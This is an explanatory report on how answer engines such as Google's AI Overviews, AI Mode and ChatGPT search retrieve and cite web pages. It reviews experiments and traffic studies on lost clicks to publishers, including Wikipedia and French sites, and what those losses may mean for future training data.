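# How answer engines change which sources get read, and what that does to future training data

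## How answer engines use web pages, and how websites were paid before

An answer engine retrieves web pages for a question and writes an answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages. The most common example is Google's AI Overviews, which are generated summaries that appear on many of Google's ordinary results pages, usually at the top. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational interface in which the generated answer replaces the list of results. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, and extended it to people without an account on February 5, 2025. Perplexity, a smaller company, offers an answer engine as its main product.

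A traditional search engine mostly supplies a list of links, and a reader who wants the answer usually has to open one. Many websites came to depend on those visits for income. An answer engine can answer the reader's question without a visit, although it still depends on websites for much of its information. This raises the questions of whether people will end up reading fewer and larger sources, and whether weaker reasons to publish will degrade the text that later language models learn from.

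### From crawl to click

Answer engines get web pages through crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. According to OpenAI's documentation, OAI-SearchBot fetches pages for ChatGPT's search features, GPTBot gathers text that may be used for training, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. Websites use a file named robots.txt to state what crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and OpenAI warns that the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its visits.

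The search company then stores the fetched pages in an index, a database built for fast lookup. Google uses the same index for its ordinary results and its AI Overviews (Liu 2026, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*), so a page outside that index cannot appear in an overview.

When somebody asks a question, the engine may search for much more than the words they typed. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the system might also look up the best herbicides, how to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent them. ChatGPT works similarly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which put 651 questions to OpenAI and Google models through their programming interfaces in autumn 2026, reports that one ChatGPT search call sends about four queries and gets back a single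 pooled, re-ranked list of pages.

With fan-out, a page that ranks poorly for the user's own wording can still become a source through one of the extra queries. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8 percent did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, which fan-out may help explain.

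In the next step, synthesis, a language model receives the question and material from the retrieved pages, then writes an answer. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation. The model also draws on its training, so a sentence in the answer may not come from any of the retrieved pages. Finally, the engine adds citations, which the reader may click.

### Retrieval, citation, visits and training

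When people say that an answer engine "used" a page, they may mean that the engine retrieved it, that the engine cited it, that a reader visited it, or that a company trained a model on it. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence about one of these events as evidence about another.

Answer engines seem to cite only pages that their searches return, but they don't cite all of those pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, all 22,315 web addresses that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, collected on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three to four. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92 percent of answers.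 These figures are a poor guide to late 2026, because the models are now old and the logs come from programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the public products. The logs were also incomplete. OpenAI's models appeared to cite nearly everything they read, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to OpenAI disclosing only some of the pages.

A citation is also weak evidence that a page influenced the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats an engine's choice of a page and the page's apparent effect on the answer's wording and structure as separate quantities. The linked page may not even support the statement it is cited for.

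Most of the traffic disappears between the citation and the visit. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users clicked through to an outside website (a referral) in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 percent of Google queries. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session is a different unit from a query and many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search.

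Training differs from the other three in its timing. A company gathers a training corpus, the text a language model learns from, and the finished model can draw on that text for as long as people use the model, without fetching the pages again. The model can also answer without searching. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, 15.6 percent of answers involved no recorded website visit, even though the models were in search mode.

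Opting out of AI search takes effect much sooner than opting out of AI training. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to adjust after a site blocks OAI-SearchBot, and Google says its setting for leaving AI Overviews takes effect within one to two days. According to Liu, the search-marketing firm Zyppy tried Google's setting on its own site in September 2026 and reported that its appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99 percent within an hour. Blocking a training crawler doesn't change existing models. It can affect only models later trained on newer text, and even then older copies of the page may survive in archives. Researchers can therefore measure effects on traffic within weeks, but any effect of missing pages on models will appear later and be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in training.

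### The exchange of content for visits

Before answer engines, websites let search engines copy their pages and received visitors in return, but rarely money. UCLA Anderson Review describes the trip from Google to the site that held the answer as "the business model of the open web".

Websites could make money from a visit in several ways. The simplest was display advertising, where income is roughly the number of searches in which a site appears, times the share that end in a visit, times the advertising income per visit. If a site appears in 100,000 searches a month, one in ten leads to a visit, and a thousand visits bring in ten dollars, the site earns 100 dollars a month. If that share drops from 10 to 6 percent, a fall about as large as two randomized experiments have found where AI Overviews appear, the site earns 60 dollars, and its pages cost as much to write as before. Many of the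 sites that supply the answers depend on this kind of income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6 percent of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

Other sites sold subscriptions or goods, and customers often first found them through a search engine. A single visit could be worth far more to these sites than the advertising on a page. Shi and colleagues add that visits also bring contributors. An encyclopedia or question-and-answer forum written by volunteers needs readers because some of them later correct an article or answer a question. When readers stay away, such a site may lose future authors even if it loses no money.

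Publishers were unhappy with this bargain well before generated answers. Search engines showed snippets, short extracts that sometimes told readers enough, and news aggregators did the same with headlines. Publishers complained that these services took their readers. But news sites lost visits when Google News closed in Spain, one of several such episodes that Liu reviews. The UK's competition authority also cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a display much like a listing without a snippet cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent. In those cases the extract brought in more readers than it kept away. A full answer with links may not do the same, because it gives readers less reason to visit the source.

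### How much people use answer engines

The traffic-analysis firm Similarweb found AI Overviews on 43 percent of Google searches in the United States by mid-2026, up from about 15 percent a year earlier, and its competitor Semrush found them on 48 percent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). A few months before, Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7 percent. Much of the gap is probably because Xu and colleagues used trending searches, and Google says it holds overviews back on rapidly evolving topics. In their sample, overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of all others. Sites that answer questions therefore face far more overviews than the national average suggests.

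The scale of ChatGPT's search use is harder to establish. On November 2, 2026, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product work on ChatGPT, said that its volume of "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Fry named no Google figure, period or region. OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, but ChatGPT often searches without being asked, so the count depends partly on how OpenAI designs the product. Outside estimates are lower. The search-marketing company Ahrefs compared 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day with 13.7 billion Google searches, a ratio of 18 percent, but many of those prompts are requests for code or help with writing. For traditional searches, Ahrefs estimated 12 percent in February 2026, and another firm, seoClarity, estimated 7.5 percent.

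Even the highest of these figures overstates ChatGPT's importance as a source of visitors, since Ahrefs estimates that Google sends websites 190 times as much traffic. For most publishers, what Google does with its results page still matters more than what ChatGPT does. That would change if people moved their searches to ChatGPT and kept clicking as rarely as they do there now.

### The chain of claims

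The fear that answer engines will damage the supply of knowledge joins five claims:

1. Generated answers reduce visits to websites.
2. The loss falls unevenly, so that reading shifts towards fewer or larger sources.
3. Publishers respond by producing less, or by closing their pages to crawlers.
4. The text available for training changes as a result.
5. Models trained on that text become worse.

The claims differ a good deal in how well anyone has tested them, and each can fail while its neighbours hold.

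Fewer clicks per search need not mean fewer visits if people search more. If AI overviews cut clicks by 40 percent on 40 percent of searches, and those searches used to produce as many clicks as any others, total clicks fall by 16 percent, and a 19 percent rise in searches would make up the loss. Google makes a similar argument. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* calls the total number of clicks from Google's unpaid results "relatively stable" from one year to the next, and in October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing at the fastest yearly rate in five years. Even if the total is stable, some sites could lose clicks while others gain them.

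On that second claim, Google (2025) says AI Overviews show a wider range of sources than before. This refers to the links displayed on the page, and readers could see more sources while opening fewer of them.

The third claim is based on the economic reasoning that publishers who earn less from their pages have less reason to write them. But companies also publish to sell things, campaigners to persuade, and hobbyists for enjoyment. None of them needs advertising income, so a fall in traffic might have a larger effect on who writes than on how much is written. The fourth and fifth claims depend on what AI companies choose to do, since they can keep old text, buy new text and filter what they collect. The best-known version of the fifth claim is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

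A chain of five claims is less likely to be true than it seems. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. However, the later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. A site owner who objects to AI training may block crawlers without having lost any readers, and generated pages can alter the training corpus even if people write as much as ever.

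### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few websites or topics receive most of the clicks, citations or reading. Researchers measure it mainly in two ways, which can give conflicting results.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the sites on a list. It is the average absolute difference in share between all pairs of sites, including each site paired with itself, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 if all sites get equal shares and moves towards 1 as one site takes almost everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all sites. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the "effective number" of sites, meaning the number of equal-sized sites that would produce the same HHI.

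Suppose two engines each make ten citations. Engine A cites two sites five times each. Engine B cites one site six times and four others once each.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per site | 5, 5 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.40 |
| HHI | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of sites | 2 | 2.5 |

Engine B's HHI is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. Engine A draws on fewer sources than Engine B and is more concentrated by the HHI, but it is more equal by the Gini coefficient.

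The Gini coefficient also depends on which sites the researcher puts on the list. If Engine A's list also includes three sites that it could have cited but never did, its coefficient rises from 0 to 0.60, above Engine B's. The HHI stays at 0.50, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. A Gini coefficient for citations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the list includes the sites that the engine ignored. But the HHI squares each share, so small shares add very little to it, and hundreds of minor sites can drop out of an engine's answers while barely changing it.

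Measured concentration depends on the level of measurement as well as the formula. If ten households each visit only one site, and each visits a different one, the HHI within every household is 1, the highest possible value. Pooling the visits, with equal numbers from each household, lowers it to 0.10. Shi and colleagues calculate concentration at both levels because many sites can survive even when each reader sees very few of them.

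## Randomized experiments on readers

Comparing searches with and without AI Overviews can mislead, because Google shows overviews far more often on questions than on other searches, and people might open few websites after such questions even without an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one, but the paper doesn't present this gap as cause and effect.

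In a randomized experiment, researchers decide at random who sees overviews. Both groups should then ask much the same questions, so a difference in clicks that is too large for chance must come from the overviews. Researchers have run two such experiments on Google's users, and The Washington Post has run one on readers of its own website.

### Hiding AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) tested what people do when Google's AI Overviews disappear. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed an extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks.

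The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It changed nothing for 396 people. For 374, it deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The deletion was hard to spot. At the end, over 95 percent of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

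Because the extension kept a record of the overviews it deleted, Agarwal and Sen could compare like with like. They set searches where one group saw an overview against searches where the other group would have seen one. These made up about 42 percent of all searches. The April 2026 draft, which covers 70,132 searches, gives these averages:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an overview** | | |
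| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches that don't trigger one** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In that draft, overviews reduced organic clicks by 38 percent on the searches where they appeared. The June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, puts the fall at 39.8 percent and the rise in zero-click searches at 34.5 percent. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports revised averages of 0.37 clicks with an overview and 0.62 without.

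The lower half of the table is a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the groups should have behaved alike, and the small differences between them are well within chance. The flat figures for advertisements are less informative, because people click on them so rarely that the experiment could have missed a modest change.

Across all searches, people made 0.64 organic clicks per search without overviews and 0.52 with them, a drop of 19 percent. Part of that gap comes from searches that never had an overview, where the difference was probably due to chance. The loss due to overviews is closer to 16 percent of all clicks, and it would grow if Google showed them more often.

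More searching could make up for a loss of that size. Agarwal and Sen report no effect on the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches over the two weeks. The group without them made about five fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more. That result doesn't by itself rule out an increase in searching large enough to cancel the loss. Clicks per person are better evidence because they already include any change in how much people search. On searches that trigger an overview, people who saw overviews made about 16 organic clicks over the two weeks and people who didn't made about 23.5, a difference far too large to be chance.

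### Which clicks disappear

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than four in five of them. There, people made an average of 0.32 organic clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, the averages were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google chooses the position, and it may choose a lower one for searches where people want to visit a website anyway, so these results don't show that moving overviews down the page would restore publishers' traffic. An experiment would have to randomize the position to measure its effect.

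The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. The top result received 0.12 clicks per search with an overview above it, compared with 0.23 without one. But lower results lost a similar proportion of their clicks. On the draft's rounded figures, the top three results took roughly four-fifths of the clicks on ranked results with or without an overview. This is weak evidence against the idea that overviews push readers towards the top few links. It doesn't settle whether larger websites gain at the expense of smaller ones, because small sites can outrank large ones.

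The type of search mattered too. According to PPC Land, the revised paper classes 71 percent of searches as informational, meaning the person wanted to learn something. Websites lost 0.26 clicks on each of these searches that triggered an overview. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or trying to buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches. Sites that explain things therefore seem more likely to lose clicks than shops do.

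People over 37 reacted more strongly than younger ones, and people who said they were comfortable with AI tools reacted more strongly than those who weren't. Differences by sex and race were small.

### Satisfaction with the results

Overviews might justify the lost visits if they save people time. Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their search experience after the two weeks. Both groups gave average scores of about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, with no meaningful difference between the groups.

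Campaigners have emphasized this finding. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) argues that competition authorities in Europe, the UK and Brazil now have the evidence that a US judge found missing in September 2025, when he refused to make Google let publishers opt out of its AI features. The article's headline says that overviews "Give Users Nothing", which is a stronger claim than the survey can support. Agarwal told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might gain a little convenience on each search and have forgotten it by the end of the fortnight. The survey also didn't test whether participants had found correct answers, or how quickly.

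Clicks are also a poor measure of benefit. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when a search ends without a click because the results page answered the question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither a click nor its absence always means success. A person who opens three sites may be enjoying the reading or failing to find an answer.

Still, people in the AI Mode group gave much lower scores, so the survey could detect a large change in experience. Any benefit from overviews was probably too small for people to remember when asked about their searching in general.

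### AI Mode and a second experiment

The AI Mode group clicked even less, making 0.36 organic clicks per search, against 0.52 for people using ordinary Google with overviews. Seventy percent of their searches led to no click, against 60 percent. Agarwal and Sen treat these figures as exploratory because so many people dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that forced Google back to plain web results. If the people who most liked visiting websites were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate how much AI Mode reduces clicks to publishers. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which raises the number of clicks per search and so biases the results in the opposite direction.

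Dropout may also have skewed the survey scores. In the revised paper, the AI Mode group rated both satisfaction and quality of information more than a point lower on the five-point scale. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave the study, so the true drop may be larger.

Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa ran the second experiment on Google, with 1,100 participants, and published it in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. They too registered their plan in advance and observed people's everyday searches. They compared ordinary Google with two other versions, one without AI Overviews or AI Mode and one with only AI Mode. According to *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026), a search marketer's summary of the paper, removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website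 by 8.8 percentage points, and the AI Mode version lowered it by 18.8 points.

Removing the AI features had about the same effect as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where hiding overviews raised the share of all searches with at least one organic click from 40 to 50 percent. Because two teams working separately found an overall effect of about nine or ten points, a fault in one team's software is unlikely to have produced the result. They agree less well on AI Mode, where Agarwal and Sen found a fall of ten points. The two teams treated follow-up questions and dropouts differently, which may explain some of that gap.

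Wang and colleagues also found that people in the AI Mode group had fewer search sessions and spent longer on each, without making more searches per session. They trusted the results less, felt less in control, and found the service less useful. In written comments, some complained that the choice of sources was narrow and that it was difficult to reach a particular website. Clicks to news sites fell, as did clicks to Reddit and Wikipedia, which are among the largest sites on the web.

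AI Mode also increased the use of rival search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo by 11.2 percentage points, so some of the website visits lost from Google may have come through those engines instead. This matters for forecasts because people who can't avoid AI Mode on Google can still switch to another search engine.

### The dispute over click quality

Google disputes that fewer clicks per search mean a loss for the web. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to Digiday. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Reid also called the clicks that follow an AI Overview "higher-quality clicks", from people who intend more strongly to buy and who stay longer. On this view, overviews mostly remove visits in which somebody opens a page, takes one fact and leaves.

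An experiment can test this argument by measuring the share of visits that people abandon within seconds. Suppose 100 searches without overviews lead to 62 visits, 25 of which are these quick exits. If overviews removed only the quick exits, their share would drop from 40 percent to zero. The share should still drop if overviews also removed some good visits, as long as they removed a larger proportion of the quick exits.

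For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen looked for this pattern in three measures: whether people used the back button to return to Google, whether they "bounced" (stayed less than ten seconds and did nothing further on the site), and how long they spent on the page. None differed meaningfully between the groups with and without overviews. The lost visits seem to have been about as good, on average, as the ones that remained.

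Google could be measuring something else. Sen told Seufert that the researchers couldn't see purchases, and that Google may have used a much larger sample or looked at particular kinds of user. Agarwal and Sen put clicks on the links inside overviews at about 8 percent of all clicks, which Sen acknowledged left only a small number to study. Readers who follow those links may well be unusually interested, but if visits fall by 40 percent, each remaining visit must be worth about two-thirds more to keep a site's income level. A site funded by display advertising sees little of that extra value if people stay no longer than before.

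### Phones, habits and publishers' reactions

Agarwal and Sen's participants had volunteered to be tracked, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. An overview fills more of a phone's screen and pushes the first ordinary result further down, so the effect could be larger there. But people may also use their phones for different kinds of search, so nobody can work out the mobile figure from the desktop one.

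The initial experiment also lasted only two weeks. About 60 percent of participants then kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the groups. Sen said the results were consistent in both periods, and whichever group had its overviews hidden made more organic clicks. The effect therefore appears and disappears quickly, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to one set of people.

Slower changes in habit are harder to detect. By 2026 everybody in the experiment had lived with overviews for well over a year. If they had already learned to look for an answer on Google's page, they would have kept doing so in the weeks without overviews, and the experiment would understate how much clicking has changed since 2024. Sen said the effect could change if people learn to scroll past overviews, as they have learned to ignore other things on a page, or if Google moves them towards AI Mode,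 where they click less. Google has also been making the links in overviews more prominent, and neither experiment measured the effect of that redesign.

Randomly assigning readers can't show how publishers respond to losing visits. A thousand people's clicks are too few for any website to notice, so both groups searched the same web. Outside the experiment, a publisher that loses two-fifths of its visits from affected searches may write fewer articles, rewrite its pages to attract citations, or put them behind a paywall.

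The 40 percent figure doesn't predict what a single website would gain by leaving AI Overviews, because the extension deleted the whole overview. If one site withdraws, Google can still write the overview from other sites' pages, and readers will still see it above that site's link. The figure also doesn't measure the loss for any particular site, which depends on how many of its visits come from affected searches. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) study the arrival of overviews in the United States. They point out that only part of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from there, and that Google showed overviews on only some searches.

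### An answer engine inside one newspaper

People who visit fewer websites may still learn about a wide range of subjects, since one answer can draw on several articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, using data from The Washington Post, which tested its answer engine, Ask The Post AI, before launching it. Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, the newspaper divided 37,561 readers into two groups when they first used the search box on its website. One group saw the usual list of Post articles, while the other saw the same kind of list below a generated answer that cited up to five Post articles.

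Lee and colleagues used software to sort the archive into 58 news topics, then added up what each reader consumed. Each article opened and each answer displayed counted as one unit. They divided an article's unit among the topics it covered, and an answer's unit according to the average mix of topics in the articles it cited.

By this measure, the answers gave readers more in common and also broadened what they consumed. The researchers defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without answers. Consumption of those topics rose by 69 percent, from 0.68 to 1.14 units per reader, while consumption of the other 44 topics rose by 95 percent. Readers therefore had more topics in common, although those topics made up a smaller part of what they consumed. The effective number of topics per reader, which Lee and colleagues calculate from entropy rather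 than the HHI, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The ten most popular topics' share of a reader's consumption fell from 40.7 to 36.7 percent.

These results depend heavily on counting a displayed answer as reading, though nobody knows whether readers finished the answers or even looked at them. A reader with the answer engine could be counted as reading something just by searching, while a reader without it had to open an article. An answer also tends to look broader than an article because the researchers average the topics of up to five sources.

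Most of the change disappears when only articles are counted, not answers. The share of readers who opened at least one article mainly about a shared topic was 36.9 percent without the answer engine and 35.1 percent with it, and the spread of topics in each reader's articles didn't differ significantly between the groups. Lee and colleagues reply that counting only articles ignores information that readers received, which is a fair point, because somebody who reads a summary of five articles has learned something from it. They also repeated the analysis with other ways of measuring the answers' content and got similar results. But even when only articles are counted, those that people opened with the answer engine leaned towards less popular topics and were less concentrated across the group as a whole.

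The Post ran the test itself, and the proportion of readers assigned to the answer engine varied from day to day. The groups' behaviour before the first search differed slightly, but by more than chance would explain. Adjusting for those differences and for the week in which people joined barely changed the results, so this weakness in the assignment is probably minor.

The Post's readers opened 18 percent fewer articles per search when they had the answer engine, but they searched 29 percent more often, so each reader opened about 6 percent more articles in total. Google's users showed no clear rise in searching, and their clicks fell by much more. The setting probably explains a good part of this difference. The Post's readers had already chosen the newspaper, and after about 14 percent of searches they opened an article that an answer had cited. Any follow-up search also kept them on the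 Post's website and gave them another chance to open an article there, whereas a follow-up search on Google keeps users on Google. A newspaper's own answer engine could therefore increase its readership even if other companies' answer engines reduce it.

The experiment is much less informative about which publishers people read. Every article in both groups came from The Washington Post, so the HHI for publishers was always 1. An engine that searches the whole web could answer questions on politics, medicine and gardening from the same few large sites, so its users would see many topics but few publishers. Lee and colleagues warn that this could happen with services such as AI Overviews and Perplexity. An experiment to test this would have to compare the websites people open with and without generated answers. A thousand participants may be too few, because most small sites would get only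 a few visits in either group.

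## Traffic before and after AI answers arrived

The experiments on Google's users were too small to show what happened to any one website. Traffic records cover all of a site's visitors and can go back years, but many things besides AI Overviews affect them. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. Researchers can't tell from that total whether the missing readers found their answers on Google's results page, asked a chatbot or watched a video. To isolate the effect of overviews, they have to estimate how traffic would have changed without them.

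### Wikipedia in two languages

A difference-in-differences study estimates the effect of AI overviews by comparing a group exposed to them with one that wasn't. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but didn't begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use this delay in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

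They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions. Wikimedia publishes the number of visits that each article receives from search engines, and the researchers used the monthly counts from December 2023 to December 2024. A surge of worldwide interest in a subject should raise traffic to both versions of an article, so it shouldn't distort the comparison. The English–German pairs had these averages:

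| Search visits per article per month | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Change in visits | −663 | −68 |
| Change in percent | −15.7% | −10.8% |

Search traffic fell for both the English and the German articles. If the English articles had lost the same proportion as the German ones, they would have received about 3,764 visits a month after April. They received 5.45 percent fewer, which is the estimated effect of the launch. The comparison with French articles gives 4.82 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost roughly 100 million visits a month.

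The comparison is valid only if the two editions would have changed by the same proportion without overviews. Researchers can't test this parallel-trends assumption directly, but they can check whether the editions moved together before the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant difference in trend between December and April, and no significant effect when they pretended the launch had happened in March. Some individual months did differ by more than chance would explain, though not by much.

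They also calculated how far the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became uncertain. In the German comparison, the effect remains clear if each month's drift after the launch is no more than 40 percent of the largest monthly drift before it. The French limit is 35 percent. The researchers find this reassuring because the drift could build up over eight months. But drifts as large as one that occurred before the launch could have produced the result. The data also begin only in December 2023, so the researchers can't tell whether English traffic normally falls further than German traffic between winter and summer.

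The choice of comparison language affects the estimate more than any of these checks. Google launched overviews in Japan in August 2024, so Japanese articles can serve as a comparison until July. Their search traffic rose slightly while English traffic fell, which gives an estimated effect of 16.5 percent, three times the German figure. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer German and French because earlier research found that people in those countries look for information online much as Americans do. Their reason is sensible, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

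### Why the estimate fell from 15 percent to 5

An early draft of the same study put the loss at about 15 percent, and people still cite that number. The draft measured all page views, including those that didn't come from search. It compared 52,262 English articles with their versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared the number of views lost, whereas the later version compares proportions.

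That last change seems to explain most of the difference. In the table above, an English article lost 595 more visits a month than its German counterpart, which is 14 percent of the English article's original traffic. But English articles started with almost seven times as many visits, so they would have lost far more even if both editions had shrunk by the same percentage. Comparing proportions avoids this problem. The early draft included this comparison as a check on its main result, and the loss was 3.5 percent. The draft's 15 percent figure is therefore best not used.

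### Averages over a whole site

Wikipedia's 5 percent fall can be consistent with the fall of about 40 percent that Agarwal and Sen found in their experiment, because they counted only searches that triggered an overview, while the Wikipedia figure covers all visits from search engines. Only about 40 percent of those visits came from the United States, and Google handles about 90 percent of searches. If overviews appeared on 38 percent of the American Google searches that would otherwise send visitors to Wikipedia, and cut clicks from those searches by 40 percent, the fall across the site would be 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38 × 0.40, or about 5.5 percent.

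However, 38 percent is high for 2024, since Similarweb's figure for all American searches was about 15 percent as late as mid-2025. At that rate, the site would have lost at most 5.4 percent of its search traffic even if overviews had removed every click. Overviews were probably more common on the factual questions that Wikipedia answers, and Google launched them in many other countries during the second half of 2024. Even so, part of the measured loss may have another cause. For instance, if Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans did, the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting loss to overviews.

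### The French launch

France got overviews much later than most countries, on July 22, 2026. The single launch date makes a change in traffic easier to spot, but Google introduced AI Mode on the same day, so the effects of the two are mixed. According to SE Ranking's *AI Overviews just launched in France*, overviews appeared for 52.6 percent of the search terms it tested, nearly twice the rate it had recorded in the first month in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

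In September, Ahrefs published a study of 963 domains using data from Search Console, the service in which Google shows website owners how often their pages appear in search results and how many clicks they get. It compared the 28 days before the launch with the nine days after it. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Overviews*, gives the main results:

| Domains | Measure | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| All 963 | Clicks | −8.8% |
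| All 963 | Click-through rate | −5.7% |
| French ".fr" domains | Clicks | −12.3% |
| Overviews on more than 20% of queries | Click-through rate | −23.1% |

The click-through rate is clicks divided by the number of times a site appears in the results. The sites with the most overviews lost by far the most, which is consistent with overviews causing the fall. After Ahrefs used a control group to adjust for other changes, the loss for these sites was 24.8 percent, close to the unadjusted figure.

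Clicks fell by more than the click-through rate did, which suggests that the sites also appeared in fewer searches. That may be because of the French summer holidays, since a summary on the results page wouldn't obviously make the sites appear less often. Nine days in late July are also too few to show what happens once people get used to overviews. *Studie* (Dobler, 2026) reports a later Ahrefs measurement, in which click-through was 24.4 percent lower on French searches with an overview. The effect was smaller than in the American experiment, perhaps because French users were less used to relying on the summaries.

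### Worst cases and typical losses

French sites fared very differently. Gabe (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Roll Out in France, Revealing the Clearest Evidence Yet*, presents Search Console records from five of them. One fell from about 750 clicks a day to about 400 as soon as overviews arrived. It still appeared in results as often as before, so lost visibility is unlikely to explain the drop. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*, another site fell from about 80 clicks a day to 25, while two of the five held steady.

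Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Overviews in France*, reports that some sites lost "up to 69%" of their clicks. This matches the fall from 80 to 25 clicks a day at a very small site. Anyone who examines enough sites will find a few with enormous losses, and the largest loss is likely to grow with the number of sites examined. Small sites are especially likely to produce extreme percentages because their daily numbers vary so much.

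The same caution applies to the best-known figure from a publisher. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition authority that overviews had reduced click-through by up to 89 percent. The company wanted the authority to restrain Google, so it had a reason to choose its most striking example. The figure may be accurate, but it is the largest fall that DMG Media reported, and the company's total traffic may have fallen far less. If 2 percent of a site's search visits come from searches that lose 89 percent of their clicks, and the rest are unaffected, the site loses about 1.8 percent of its search visits.

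Ahrefs's headline figure for the United States, a 58% drop in clicks as of December 2025, also applies only to the top-ranked result on searches with an AI overview (Law, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*). The figure is plausible for that position, since the top result lost about half of its clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it is a poor guide to a website's total traffic.

Click-through rates can fall without clicks falling. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked 53 brands, and WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like* reports how their pages cited in AI Overviews performed. In September 2025 the pages appeared 15.8 million times and received 398,798 clicks. In October they appeared 33.1 million times and received 400,271. The click-through rate fell by half, from 2.52 to 1.21 percent, while clicks rose slightly. Seer Interactive says in *AIO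 Impact on Google CTR* (2026) that its forecast of further decline proved wrong in January and February 2026, when click-through rates on affected searches recovered a little.

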